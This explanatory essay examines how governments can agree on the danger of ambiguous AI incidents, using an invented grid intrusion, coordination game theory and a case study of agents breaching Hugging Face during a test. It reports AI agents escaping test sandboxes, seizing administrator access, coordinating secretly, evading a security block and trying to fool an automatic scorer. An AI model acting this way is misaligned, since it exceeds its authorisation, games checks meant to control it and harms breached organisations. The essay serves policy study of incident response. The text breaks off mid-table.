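# How states can agree on whether an ambiguous AI event is dangerous

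## What an ambiguous AI event is and what agreeing about it involves

An ambiguous AI event is one involving an artificial intelligence (AI) system, where competent observers could reasonably disagree about the event's cause, extent or danger. Such events cross borders easily because AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, can reach computers in any country. When an event does cross borders, the governments concerned may try for a joint diagnosis, which is an account, shared by two or more states, of what happened, why, and how dangerous it is. The states can reach this account together or accept it from a common source. One thesis is that states need a joint diagnosis before they can do anything else together about a dangerous system, whether they want to shut it down, monitor it or keep rivals from clashing over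 it. Whether the thesis is right depends a good deal on what a diagnosis contains.

### An invented case

Suppose the security staff of a power company in Country B find software in their network that none of them installed. It has collected passwords and mapped the links between the office computers and the controllers that run the substations. The power has stayed on. The software's traffic leads back to AI agents that a laboratory in Country A runs on rented servers. A day later, the laboratory confirms that the agents are its own and says it has stopped them. This scenario is plausible, given the new research that Sabin (2026) reported on in October in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*.

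Each government now has at least four readings open to it.

The agents may have escaped from a test. Perhaps the laboratory was measuring how well they break into a mock network, and someone left a route from the mock network to the real one. In October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said that AI models under test had entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed similar episodes.

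A person may also have ordered the intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an attacker who used an agent to attack a telecommunications provider and 13 organisations whose systems the provider hosted, occasionally sending the agent messages as short as "Go on". Malbear Labs, which found the attacker's files, thought the operator was likely of Chinese origin but did not link the attack to a state. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland has confirmed five attacks with AI agents, two of which succeeded against critical infrastructure.

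A more serious possibility is that the agents were acting against their developer's wishes. That would suggest loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably constrain or stop it. This can be hard to distinguish from a leaked test. CERT-In said the agents in the Indian cases "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks", which could describe either a poorly contained test or a system that disregards its limits. An agent may also act on its own initiative when a human is behind the attack. In the telecom attack, after security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement without direction from the operator.

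Finally, the event may be a harmless fault. For example, a contractor may have hired the laboratory's agents for maintenance without telling the security staff. This explanation is reassuring, but Mariami Tkeshelashvili, a policy researcher, warns in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that people often dismiss worrying behaviour in deployed systems as "glitches".

Country B has foreign AI agents in its grid but none of the laboratory's records. Country A can get the records, but would much prefer the event to have been a test or a fault. The two governments can therefore reach different conclusions even if both are sensible and honest.

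### The five questions

Diagnosis is really five questions, and two governments can agree on some of them while disagreeing on others. A week into the invented case, the answers might run like this:

| Question | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Yes | Yes |
| What caused it? | A test with a faulty connection | Probably an order from someone in Country A |
| Is it still going on? | No, the laboratory stopped the agents | Apparently not, but we have not checked every controller |
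| How bad could it become? | Embarrassing, no worse | A winter blackout on command |
| Who must act? | The laboratory, which already has | Country A's government, which must open the laboratory's records |

Even establishing whether an event happened can be hard. None of the Indian organisations noticed the intrusions, and they found out only because the AI companies disclosed them. In the telecom case, the agent claimed in its own reports to have access to what Malbear described as millions of patient records. Malbear does not say in its post whether anyone checked this with the victims. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how far public sources can reveal loss of control, recommends that analysts treat AI companies' safety disclosures as critically as any other source. It also concedes that public sources cannot replace regulators' access.

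Asking what caused an event also means asking who was running the system and whether anyone intended what it did. Intent affects the choice of remedy. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where an AI system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, which can happen when, for example, many agents interact faster than people can supervise them. For accidents he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that operators can quickly reset, because the trouble ends once the systems stop setting each other off. For adversarial cases he recommends planned measures that escalate in stages, because an adversary adapts.

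Stopping an agent does not show that the event is over. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained adversarial system could leave dormant copies on other devices. CERT-In found that victims who did not fully clean up after criminals broke in with AI tools suffered deeper attacks within days.

Judging how bad an event could become requires a forecast, so two governments may share every log file and still disagree because they expect different things of AI systems next year. Who must act is partly a legal and political question. According to Gruetzemacher, when a system has entrenched itself in several countries, a government must choose between coordinating with other states and violating their sovereignty. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) notes that the agent incidents of 2026 have already exposed poor coordination among the organisations responsible.

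The closest thing to a trial of partial agreement is a tabletop exercise that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran for RAND, an American research institute, and reported in *Infinite Potential* (2025). They ran one scenario four times with about fifty players in all, including current and former US officials. The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it.

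It was clear to the players that there had been an attack, but their response depended on who had carried it out. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They judged these responses mutually exclusive and added that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive ones.

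Yet the players also found measures worth taking whatever the cause, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Agreement on the first question alone was therefore useful, though not enough for the largest decisions. All the players took the American side, so the exercise is much better evidence of how one government reasons under uncertainty than of how two would settle a disagreement. A further limit is that RAND deliberately weighted the scenario towards loss of control.

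Diagnosis is related to notification, attribution and response but differs from each. Notification means telling another state that an event has occurred, which doesn't imply agreement about what the event means. Attribution means naming the party behind an event, which partly explains the cause but leaves the other questions open. Response is what governments and companies do about the event, and it may have to start before the diagnosis is complete.

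### What an early sign might be a sign of

A government needs some idea of the worst case to judge how bad an event could become. People planning for international capacity consider roughly three worst cases: a fast takeover by an AI system, a gradual loss of control, and a conflict among several states and their AI systems.

In a fast takeover, a system surpasses human abilities and seizes control before anyone can organise against it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, describes a jump far past human intelligence that might take months or "even minutes". It acknowledges that a jump that fast may not be achievable. An early sign might be an agent gathering resources its task does not require. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list unauthorised resource acquisition and self-preserving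 behaviour among seven indicators of loss of control. In the invented case, the stolen passwords would look much worse if the agents had used them to rent servers and copy themselves there.

Loss of control can also happen gradually, without any such moment. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, where a system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), passive loss can happen even if every system does as its user wishes, because competition pushes people to hand over more and more to AI. The same paper describes another slow route, in which repeated disruptions wear down a society's capacity to respond until its systems fail together. The early signs of gradual loss give little warning. For example,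 the power company might be on its seventh such intrusion of the year, and the ministry might have stopped asking for reports.

The third family centres on states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists war as a failure separate from misaligned AI. Its examples include the United States and China sabotaging each other's AI projects, or going to war over the threat of an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI systems improving AI systems. An early sign could be an intrusion into a rival's data centre or power grid, or a military alert that follows one. The RAND players worried about this too, and asked for ways to deter other states from exploiting the confusion.

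Agents in a power company's network could be an early sign of any of these, or of none. Studying their behaviour more closely may not help much at first. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways AI could fail. In the slow one, AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what people want, and people gradually lose control. In the sudden one, systems that seek influence cause a breakdown. In both, the systems seem to work well early on, so the two might look alike for a while.

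### How much control has to be lost

Even if both governments accept that AI agents got out of a test's mock network, they can disagree about whether this was loss of control, and each can cite a respectable document. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that includes agents that leave a mock network. The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control more strictly, as having no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 edition, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopts, requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An incident in which the laboratory switched its agents off within a day meets neither report's definition.

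Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, try to bring order to this in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They doubt that the European code's drafters meant the literal reading, since the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk with significant effects on the market. Their alternative is to sort events by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From 130 works they drew 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough to cost. The result is a scale of three degrees:

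- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain, such as a coding system that wiped a company's database against instructions.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and affects everyone, as human extinction would. The other four scenarios belong here.

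The scale scores events by their cost in dollars. An event's score is 100 × log₁₀(cost) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), where $550 trillion is the top of the scale. Deviation ends at about $1.4 billion, or a score of 62. The playbook sets that boundary by adjusting a $1 billion threshold for inflation. The threshold comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached that amount.

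The same assessment set a much lower threshold, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An intrusion that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would therefore be a national-level event under the American government's rule but only a Deviation under the playbook's. Stix and colleagues also use one cost estimate for both axes of their graph, so it cannot distinguish a severe event that ends on its own from a mild one that nobody can stop. They say that the boundaries are inexact and invite better measures.

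The bigger difficulty with an ambiguous event is timing, because the degrees describe how an event turned out and governments have to diagnose it before they know. On the day of discovery, most intrusions will look like Deviation, including any that are the start of something far worse. Stix and colleagues recognize this when they call loss of control a "creeping problem" and allow that some contained cases may be warnings of larger ones. They also worry about the opposite error, of people "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control.

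Nobody has settled the point between those errors at which an emergency begins. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response and no consensus on the best warning signs. It also found that AI companies' safety frameworks had not yet aligned on how to escalate a risk. The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and it suggests that governments consider mandatory reporting. It dates from July 2025, before the incidents of 2026, and proposals for escalation criteria have since appeared, including *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

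Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, but it does not yet clearly place the invented case. The case belongs at level 2 if it counts as an isolated incident outside the laboratory. But the summary of level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. If any one of these is enough and the agents hid their tracks, the same intrusion belongs at level 4. Ritika Verma, a co-author, has explained the step from level 3 to level 4 differently, as the point where the ability to reverse course starts to break down. By that test, the level depends on whether Country B can remove the agents from its network and be sure they are gone.

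## When states must agree on the danger before acting

The strongest version of the thesis is that states can do nothing useful together about a dangerous AI system until they agree on what the danger is. Shutting a system down is expensive, so no government will do it, or let foreigners do it on its territory, until it believes the system is dangerous. Governments that fear different things will monitor for different things. Rivals that cannot tell an accident from an attack will prepare for an attack. If this is right, treaties, hotlines and inspection teams will go unused in a crisis until someone establishes what the crisis is, so states should first build the means to do that.

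Somani and colleagues found that governments lack a common framework for analysing loss-of-control risks, and they think this fragmented understanding makes early warnings harder to detect. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that nobody has put in place the technical capacity to diagnose and contain harm from AI. Chatham House (2026), a policy institute in London, thinks rapid progress on AI governance may have to wait for a crisis. It argues that how people frame the crisis will determine whether they see an incident as an isolated failure or as a bigger threat that calls for an exceptional response.

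Yet much of Chatham House's practical advice concerns capacities other than diagnosis. It wants governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties, red lines and diplomatic back-channels in advance, because decision-makers have little time in a crisis and should not negotiate from scratch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives priority to an "off switch", its term for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI development worldwide. Gruetzemacher argues that the response to a loss of control should still work when detection and verification work poorly. None of these is a direct reply to the thesis, but any of them might well justify spending the next dollar elsewhere.

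### The arithmetic of acting

Suppose that the agents in the invented case have copied themselves onto servers in both countries, and that each government is deciding whether to shut down every server that might hold a copy. Let p be the probability that the agents are dangerous, L the loss that a shutdown would avert if they are, and C the cost of the shutdown. A government that weighs these up acts when

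p × L > C

which is the same as p > C/L. The ratio C/L is its action threshold, the probability of danger above which it thinks acting is worth the cost.

Suppose L is 100 for both countries. Country B would lose little from a shutdown, so its C is 10 and it acts above p = 0.10. Country A would have to close its leading laboratory for months, so its C is 40 and it acts only above p = 0.40. If investigators from both countries review the evidence together and agree that p is 0.25, the expected loss is 25. Country B will accept a loss of 10 to avoid that, but Country A will not accept a loss of 40. The two governments have the joint diagnosis that the thesis requires, but they still disagree about whether to act.

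The two countries would also both act if Country A put p at 0.60 and Country B put it at 0.15, even though they would disagree widely about the danger. Joint action depends on whether each government's estimate exceeds its own threshold. Agreement on a number is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

So far, we have assumed that each country can protect itself by acting alone. If any surviving copy can spread again, the shutdown works only when both countries take part, so each government must also consider the probability q that the other will join. The condition for acting becomes q × p × L > C. At p = 0.25, Country B needs q to be above 10/25, or 0.4. Country A will not act at that p even if it is certain that Country B will. If Country B knows this, it will not act either.

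| Shared p | Country B (C = 10) needs q above | Country A (C = 40) needs q above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | Will not act at any q |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Even certainty about the danger does not free Country A from worrying about Country B.

Payment can sometimes replace persuasion. At p = 0.30, a joint shutdown leaves Country B 20 better off and Country A 10 worse off. If Country B paid Country A 15, both would come out 5 ahead without either changing its view of the danger. This stops working once p falls to 0.25, where the countries' combined expected benefit of 50 just equals their combined cost.

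The numbers are invented, and no government could estimate L precisely for an event without precedent. But the arithmetic gives a reason to be a little suspicious of official diagnoses. A government that faces a heavy burden can avoid it by reporting a lower p than it believes, so some disputes about what an event means will really be about who should bear that burden.

### Warnings that nobody answers

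A government's q depends on what it thinks the other government knows, including what the other knows about it. Computer scientists have studied this kind of problem since 1978, when Jim Gray formalised the coordinated attack problem. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two generals camped on hilltops above an enemy in the valley. They win if both attack at once, but a general who attacks alone loses. Their only link is a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. General A sends word to attack at dawn. He will not attack unless he knows that the message arrived, so General B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived,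 and he knows that A will not attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A would not know whether that message arrived.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee that the two generals attack together. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest such number. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and one fewer would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that we took the smallest number.

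The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels. *Common knowledge revisited* shows more generally that when messages can fail, they cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them.

The generals fail because they refuse to run any risk of attacking alone. Governments run risks all the time, so the generals' failure does not mean that every hotline is useless. But a nearly reliable line need not be nearly as good as a perfect one, as Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. In his game, only one of two players learns which situation they are in, and their computers automatically confirm each other's messages until one goes missing. However many confirmations get through,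 the players' position remains very different from common knowledge.

A country that gets no reply to a warning cannot tell whether the warning or the reply was lost. Suppose that one message in a hundred is lost, that replies are automatic, and that Country B warns Country A but hears nothing. The probability of the warning being lost was 0.01, and the probability of it arriving but the reply being lost was 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. Country B should therefore put the chance that its warning never arrived at 0.01/0.0199, or about 0.503. A more reliable line would hardly help, because it would make silence rarer but leave the two explanations for it about equally likely.

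A government that needs to be more than half sure that its partner will act will not act itself if its warning goes unanswered. The recipient knows this, so it will not act unless it is fairly sure that its reply got through. The same doubt then applies to each further confirmation, as it did with the generals. In Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996), neither general ever attacks if the loss from a failed attack is greater than the gain from a successful one.

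The two countries may still both act. Suppose that the warning is convincing enough for both to put p at 0.50, and that Country A acts on any warning it receives. Country B needs a q of only 0.20, and its q is still about 0.497 when its warning goes unanswered, so it acts without waiting for a reply. Country A needs 0.80, but it knows that Country B acts whenever Country B sends a warning, so it can safely act too. If Country A sends the warning, it will not act without a reply, but one reply is enough. The doubts would stop both countries only if each faced a cost of 40, so one government with a low cost of acting is enough to prevent this.

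People, unlike Rubinstein's computers, can also choose whether to send a message, and can send another without having had an answer. De Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, models this with two game theorists trying to arrange a date at the cinema. The stable arrangements need only the invitation, or the invitation and one reply, rather than confirmations of confirmations. Another remedy, from Morris and Shin, is to give the generals orders. If they reliably follow a rule that the second attacks on receiving the first message, and one messenger in a hundred is lost, they succeed 99 times in 100 when the enemy is unprepared.

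Telling both sides at once also helps. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs the two players on equal terms, and they can then coordinate as long as messages seldom fail. Halpern and Moses illustrate the effect of a public announcement with a puzzle. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both already knew what he announced, but Alice did not know that Bob knew it. When Bob cannot answer the first time, she realises that he must see mud on her forehead. If the father had told each child in private, neither could have worked it out. The counterpart for states would be a body that publishes its findings to every government at once, instead of intelligence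 services that brief each other in pairs.

All these models leave out the hard part of an ambiguous event, which is convincing the recipient that the warning is right. The second general believes that the enemy is unprepared once the message reaches him, but a government may acknowledge a warning within minutes and still think it is nonsense. The sender learns from the acknowledgement that the line works, which can raise q but has no bearing on p.

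### Shutting a system down

A state that can stop a system by itself does not need other states' agreement before acting. If the agents run only on the laboratory's servers, Country A can switch them off. Gruetzemacher's lowest class of containment consists of such measures, up to disrupting a single data centre.

This is a good objection to the thesis as stated, but the government that can act may not be the one that sees the danger. In the invented case, Country B's engineers are frightened, but Country A controls the switch. Country B therefore needs to persuade Country A, because Country A could act alone. A coalition can manage without universal agreement, as when the UK and the EU jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat in December 2024. Chatham House considers this a powerful political signal but notes that an attribution rarely persuades every audience. Failing to persuade a country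 is a serious problem if the servers are there, but it matters little if the coalition can do everything necessary by itself.

How much states need to agree before acting depends on what is going wrong. In a fast takeover, there may be what Gruetzemacher calls a self-exfiltration window, a short period when a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. Whoever controls those computers should act within that window, because negotiations could easily outlast it. Once the system has copies in several countries, shutting it down requires several governments to act together, and they have even less time to agree. The thesis that states must first agree on the danger is correct at that stage, but governments that wait until then to seek agreement may not reach it in time.

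Gradual loss of control fits the thesis much better. No single switch can stop it, and a state that cuts back alone bears the whole burden while its rivals carry on, so action works only if both states act. It also unfolds over years, which leaves them time to argue about p.

In a conflict between two states, each government can usually switch off its own systems but hesitates to do so first. The two might agree to stand down together while still blaming each other for starting the conflict. They would need to agree that continuing is dangerous, but they could settle the question of what caused it later.

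Governments should also demand more evidence before taking more disruptive measures. Gruetzemacher's highest class of containment includes shutting down power and production, which could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. He asks for "extremely high-confidence verification" before anyone orders it, but admits that this may be unlikely to come quickly.

### Watching for trouble

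On 28 April 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden measured abnormal radiation. It came from Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier, and the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only after Sweden pressed it. Sweden could measure the fallout without any prior agreement about Chernobyl, and its measurements provided evidence for the diagnosis. States therefore cannot always agree on a diagnosis before they start monitoring.

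There is less evidence to draw on for AI. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, says that there is no credible way to verify claims about models' capabilities, training or safety measures. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes how the thresholds that trigger a response depend on definitions, which in turn depend on data. A threshold is useless if it requires data that nobody has. China's emergency law has a similar order. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law puts monitoring and early warning before response and rescue, and that the national plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as something to monitor.

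The reply is that somebody must still decide what to look for. Gomez and colleagues give the example of two companies that study harm to their users. OpenAI counts users who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and Anthropic counts conversations with "disempowerment potential". The two measures overlap but differ, so nobody can add them up or compare them. Banks had the same problem with operational losses. They could monitor losses against common tolerances only after they had agreed on categories and reported losses consistently.

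States can agree on what to count much more easily than on how dangerous it is. If monitoring costs 1 and would catch the danger in time to avert a loss of 100, it is worth having whenever the probability of danger, p, is above 0.01. A government that puts p at 0.05 and one that puts it at 0.60 can therefore both support monitoring without first settling their disagreement. They may still object to foreign inspectors in their laboratories, which this calculation leaves out. Chatham House suggests that outside parties could start with what AI systems visibly do through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch markets before they inspect a firm.

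Monitoring must be in place before a fast takeover begins, because containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, as Somani and colleagues warn. For gradual loss of control, Gomez and colleagues' advice about continuous harms seems apt. Such harms are always present somewhere, so an alarm triggered by their presence would always be on. They would instead trigger it on an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution. That requires a baseline, which takes years of counting by an agreed method. In a conflict among states, mutual suspicion is a reason to monitor, although each side may take the other's monitoring for espionage.

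### Keeping rivals from clashing

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and some collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It requires ships that follow each other to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. It forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, and it calls for several days' notice of activities that could endanger shipping or aircraft. The navies exchange information about collisions through their attachés and meet every year to review how the agreement is working. A Soviet captain could follow these rules without believing the Americans' account of why their destroyer was there.

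This is the best counterexample to the thesis. Two hostile powers followed rules to keep their navies from clashing without agreeing about intent. The rules were useful because the two governments could not agree about it.

The navies did share a simpler diagnosis, since both crews could see that a ship had come too close, which flag it flew and which captain to complain about. AI agents have no such visible sign of who owns them. Governments could perhaps promise to announce large tests, keep their agents out of each other's power grids and identify an agent's owner on request. These promises would help if the agents in Country B's grid came from a test that had leaked, but they would help very little if the agents had escaped control, because Country A cannot promise good behaviour from agents that disregard its orders.

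Country A and Country B can still make promises about their own conduct. If Country B decides to cut a cable or disable a server abroad to stop the agents, it will want to tell Country A why before Country A's military notices, which requires a channel between them. Chatham House points to the Moscow–Washington hotline, set up by the two governments after the Cuban missile crisis, and notes that states have considered similar arrangements for cyber incidents. Country A may still think the measure is foolish, but the notice has worked if Country A does not mistake the measure for the start of a war.

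So deconfliction requires the least agreement when states fear one another most. It also has a role in a fast takeover, when states could mistake emergency measures for attacks. But the RAND players wanted to treat China as an enemy or a partner depending on the cause, which suggests that a notice without an explanation would not reassure states for long. A gradual loss of control involves few sudden moves that could be mistaken for an attack, so there is less need for deconfliction.

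### Rules agreed in advance

Governments can also agree before an event occurs. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect when their frequency strays too far from normal, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range, all without anyone meeting first to decide. Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers would extend this approach to several countries at once, using protocols the states negotiate beforehand for cutting cross-border links.

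States can also draft agreements early. Chatham House cites the amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a class of refrigerants, which was ready years before it became politically possible for countries to adopt it at Kigali in 2016. It advises drafters to fix the scope and main obligations of such agreements and leave other parts adjustable. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to state in advance which safety measures they will take when a model crosses a given capability threshold.

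Some triggers need to apply before anyone has been hurt. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty rules on reporting health events, a state must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think similar triggers for AI are justified when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single actor can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. They list three triggers: assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the exfiltration of a model's weights, and loss of developer control. Existing law often applies later. They point out that California's SB 53 counts the exfiltration of weights as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage.

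States must still agree, but they can do so before a crisis by deciding that a certain reading will trigger a certain step. This somewhat weakens the thesis about what they must do during a crisis. A country may find such a rule easier to accept while it does not know whose laboratory will trigger it.

But someone has to decide whether the trigger has been met. Anyone can look up a fall in share prices, whereas "loss of developer control" is a judgement, and Country A could insist that its laboratory never lost control of agents that it stopped within a day. Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents through their framework. Their one loss-of-control case, an autonomous agent that pursued its own strategy, was classed as an "alert", which calls for sharing information, and not as an "escalation", which calls for international coordination. That classification may well be right, but it shows that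 states would still need to assess each incident under a trigger labelled "loss of control".

False alarms also limit the use of automatic rules. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure because a mistaken shutdown would do so much harm. He makes an exception for cases where the loss of control has already damaged people's ability to respond, but only with extreme thresholds. Automatic rules are best kept for steps that do little harm and are easy to undo, such as isolating a network for an hour.

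Morris and Shin model a game in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and want to match each other. The players can coordinate on the best action if they have common knowledge of which one it is. With anything less, even a very high degree of shared belief, the only equilibrium is to take the same fixed action whatever the circumstances. Diplomacy differs greatly from this model, but the result suggests that governments would find it easier to keep a promise to "isolate these networks for 24 hours" than one to respond "in proportion to the danger".

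### The claim that survives

States must agree on the danger before acting when the action is costly and hard to undo, works only if several of them take part, and isn't covered by an existing rule. Cutting back on AI to stop a gradual loss of control meets all of these conditions. So does an emergency shutdown of power or networks in several countries, if nobody has planned for it. Even then, each government needs only an estimate of p above its own threshold and enough confidence that the others will join in, so their estimates can differ.

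Country B can therefore isolate its substations tonight, tell Country A it is doing so, and ask for the laboratory's logs. If it wants the laboratory closed, it will have to convince Country A of what the agents did.

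## Establishing what happened in an AI incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and for more than a week nobody knew whose they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could attack software. As in the invented case, the records that explained the intrusion were held by a different party from the one whose network was breached.

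### How two companies found the same incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the trouble began in May, when agents in training started leaving each other messages in a shared software store. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff linked it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked the store offline, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July. Its incident-response leaders still did not understand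 that the agents were talking to each other, or why that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" and named no culprit. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

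On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later OpenAI received another alarm about its internal systems and saw no connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. The companies now had good reason to think they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

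In 2026, ten days from the start of an attack to a public explanation is fast. The portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. A government that learns of an intrusion months later has to rely on records that may not have been kept.

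### Where the reports differ

An independent account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The investigators counted different things. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's report concentrates on what the agents reached, including 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which could see only its own side, reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. These figures don't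 conflict, but a government with only one of them could badly misjudge the size of the event.

Both reports describe deliberate cooperation. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation. METR explains how the collective worked. One agent inherited the notes of the agent that had started the board, and handed out tasks. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had received work traceable to that agent. Agents also announced plans and gave others a chance to veto them, although one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Some ruined their own chances in the test to gather information for the rest. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% joined the attack once it began.

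METR warns that the AI tools it used may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. *The Crowd in the Machine* repeats the warning and points out that some agents challenged the others or refused to join, so treating the collective as a single actor is misleading.

The reports disagree more seriously about motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, and it treats the break-in as an attempt to steal answers. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR used AI tools to examine 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The tools classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for around 60 agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' work for roughly 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and it believes the two motives were often hard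 to separate.

OpenAI's figures fit METR's reading fairly well. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents had concluded that their task was impossible, and an impossible task has no answer to steal. Hugging Face's account may also have changed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a correction to the companies' public accounts that replaced strong language about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

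What the agents were doing matters for judging how bad an AI incident could become. If agents steal answers, a developer can fix the broken tasks and guard the answers better. Agents that spend days working together to defeat a check on their own behaviour are a worse sign, because people will depend on similar checks to control more capable systems.

### The evidence and who holds it

A diagnosis of an event like this one draws on four kinds of evidence, and the developer holds three of them.

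| Evidence | Main holder | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | Developer | What the agents did, in what order | Agents may falsify or erase entries |
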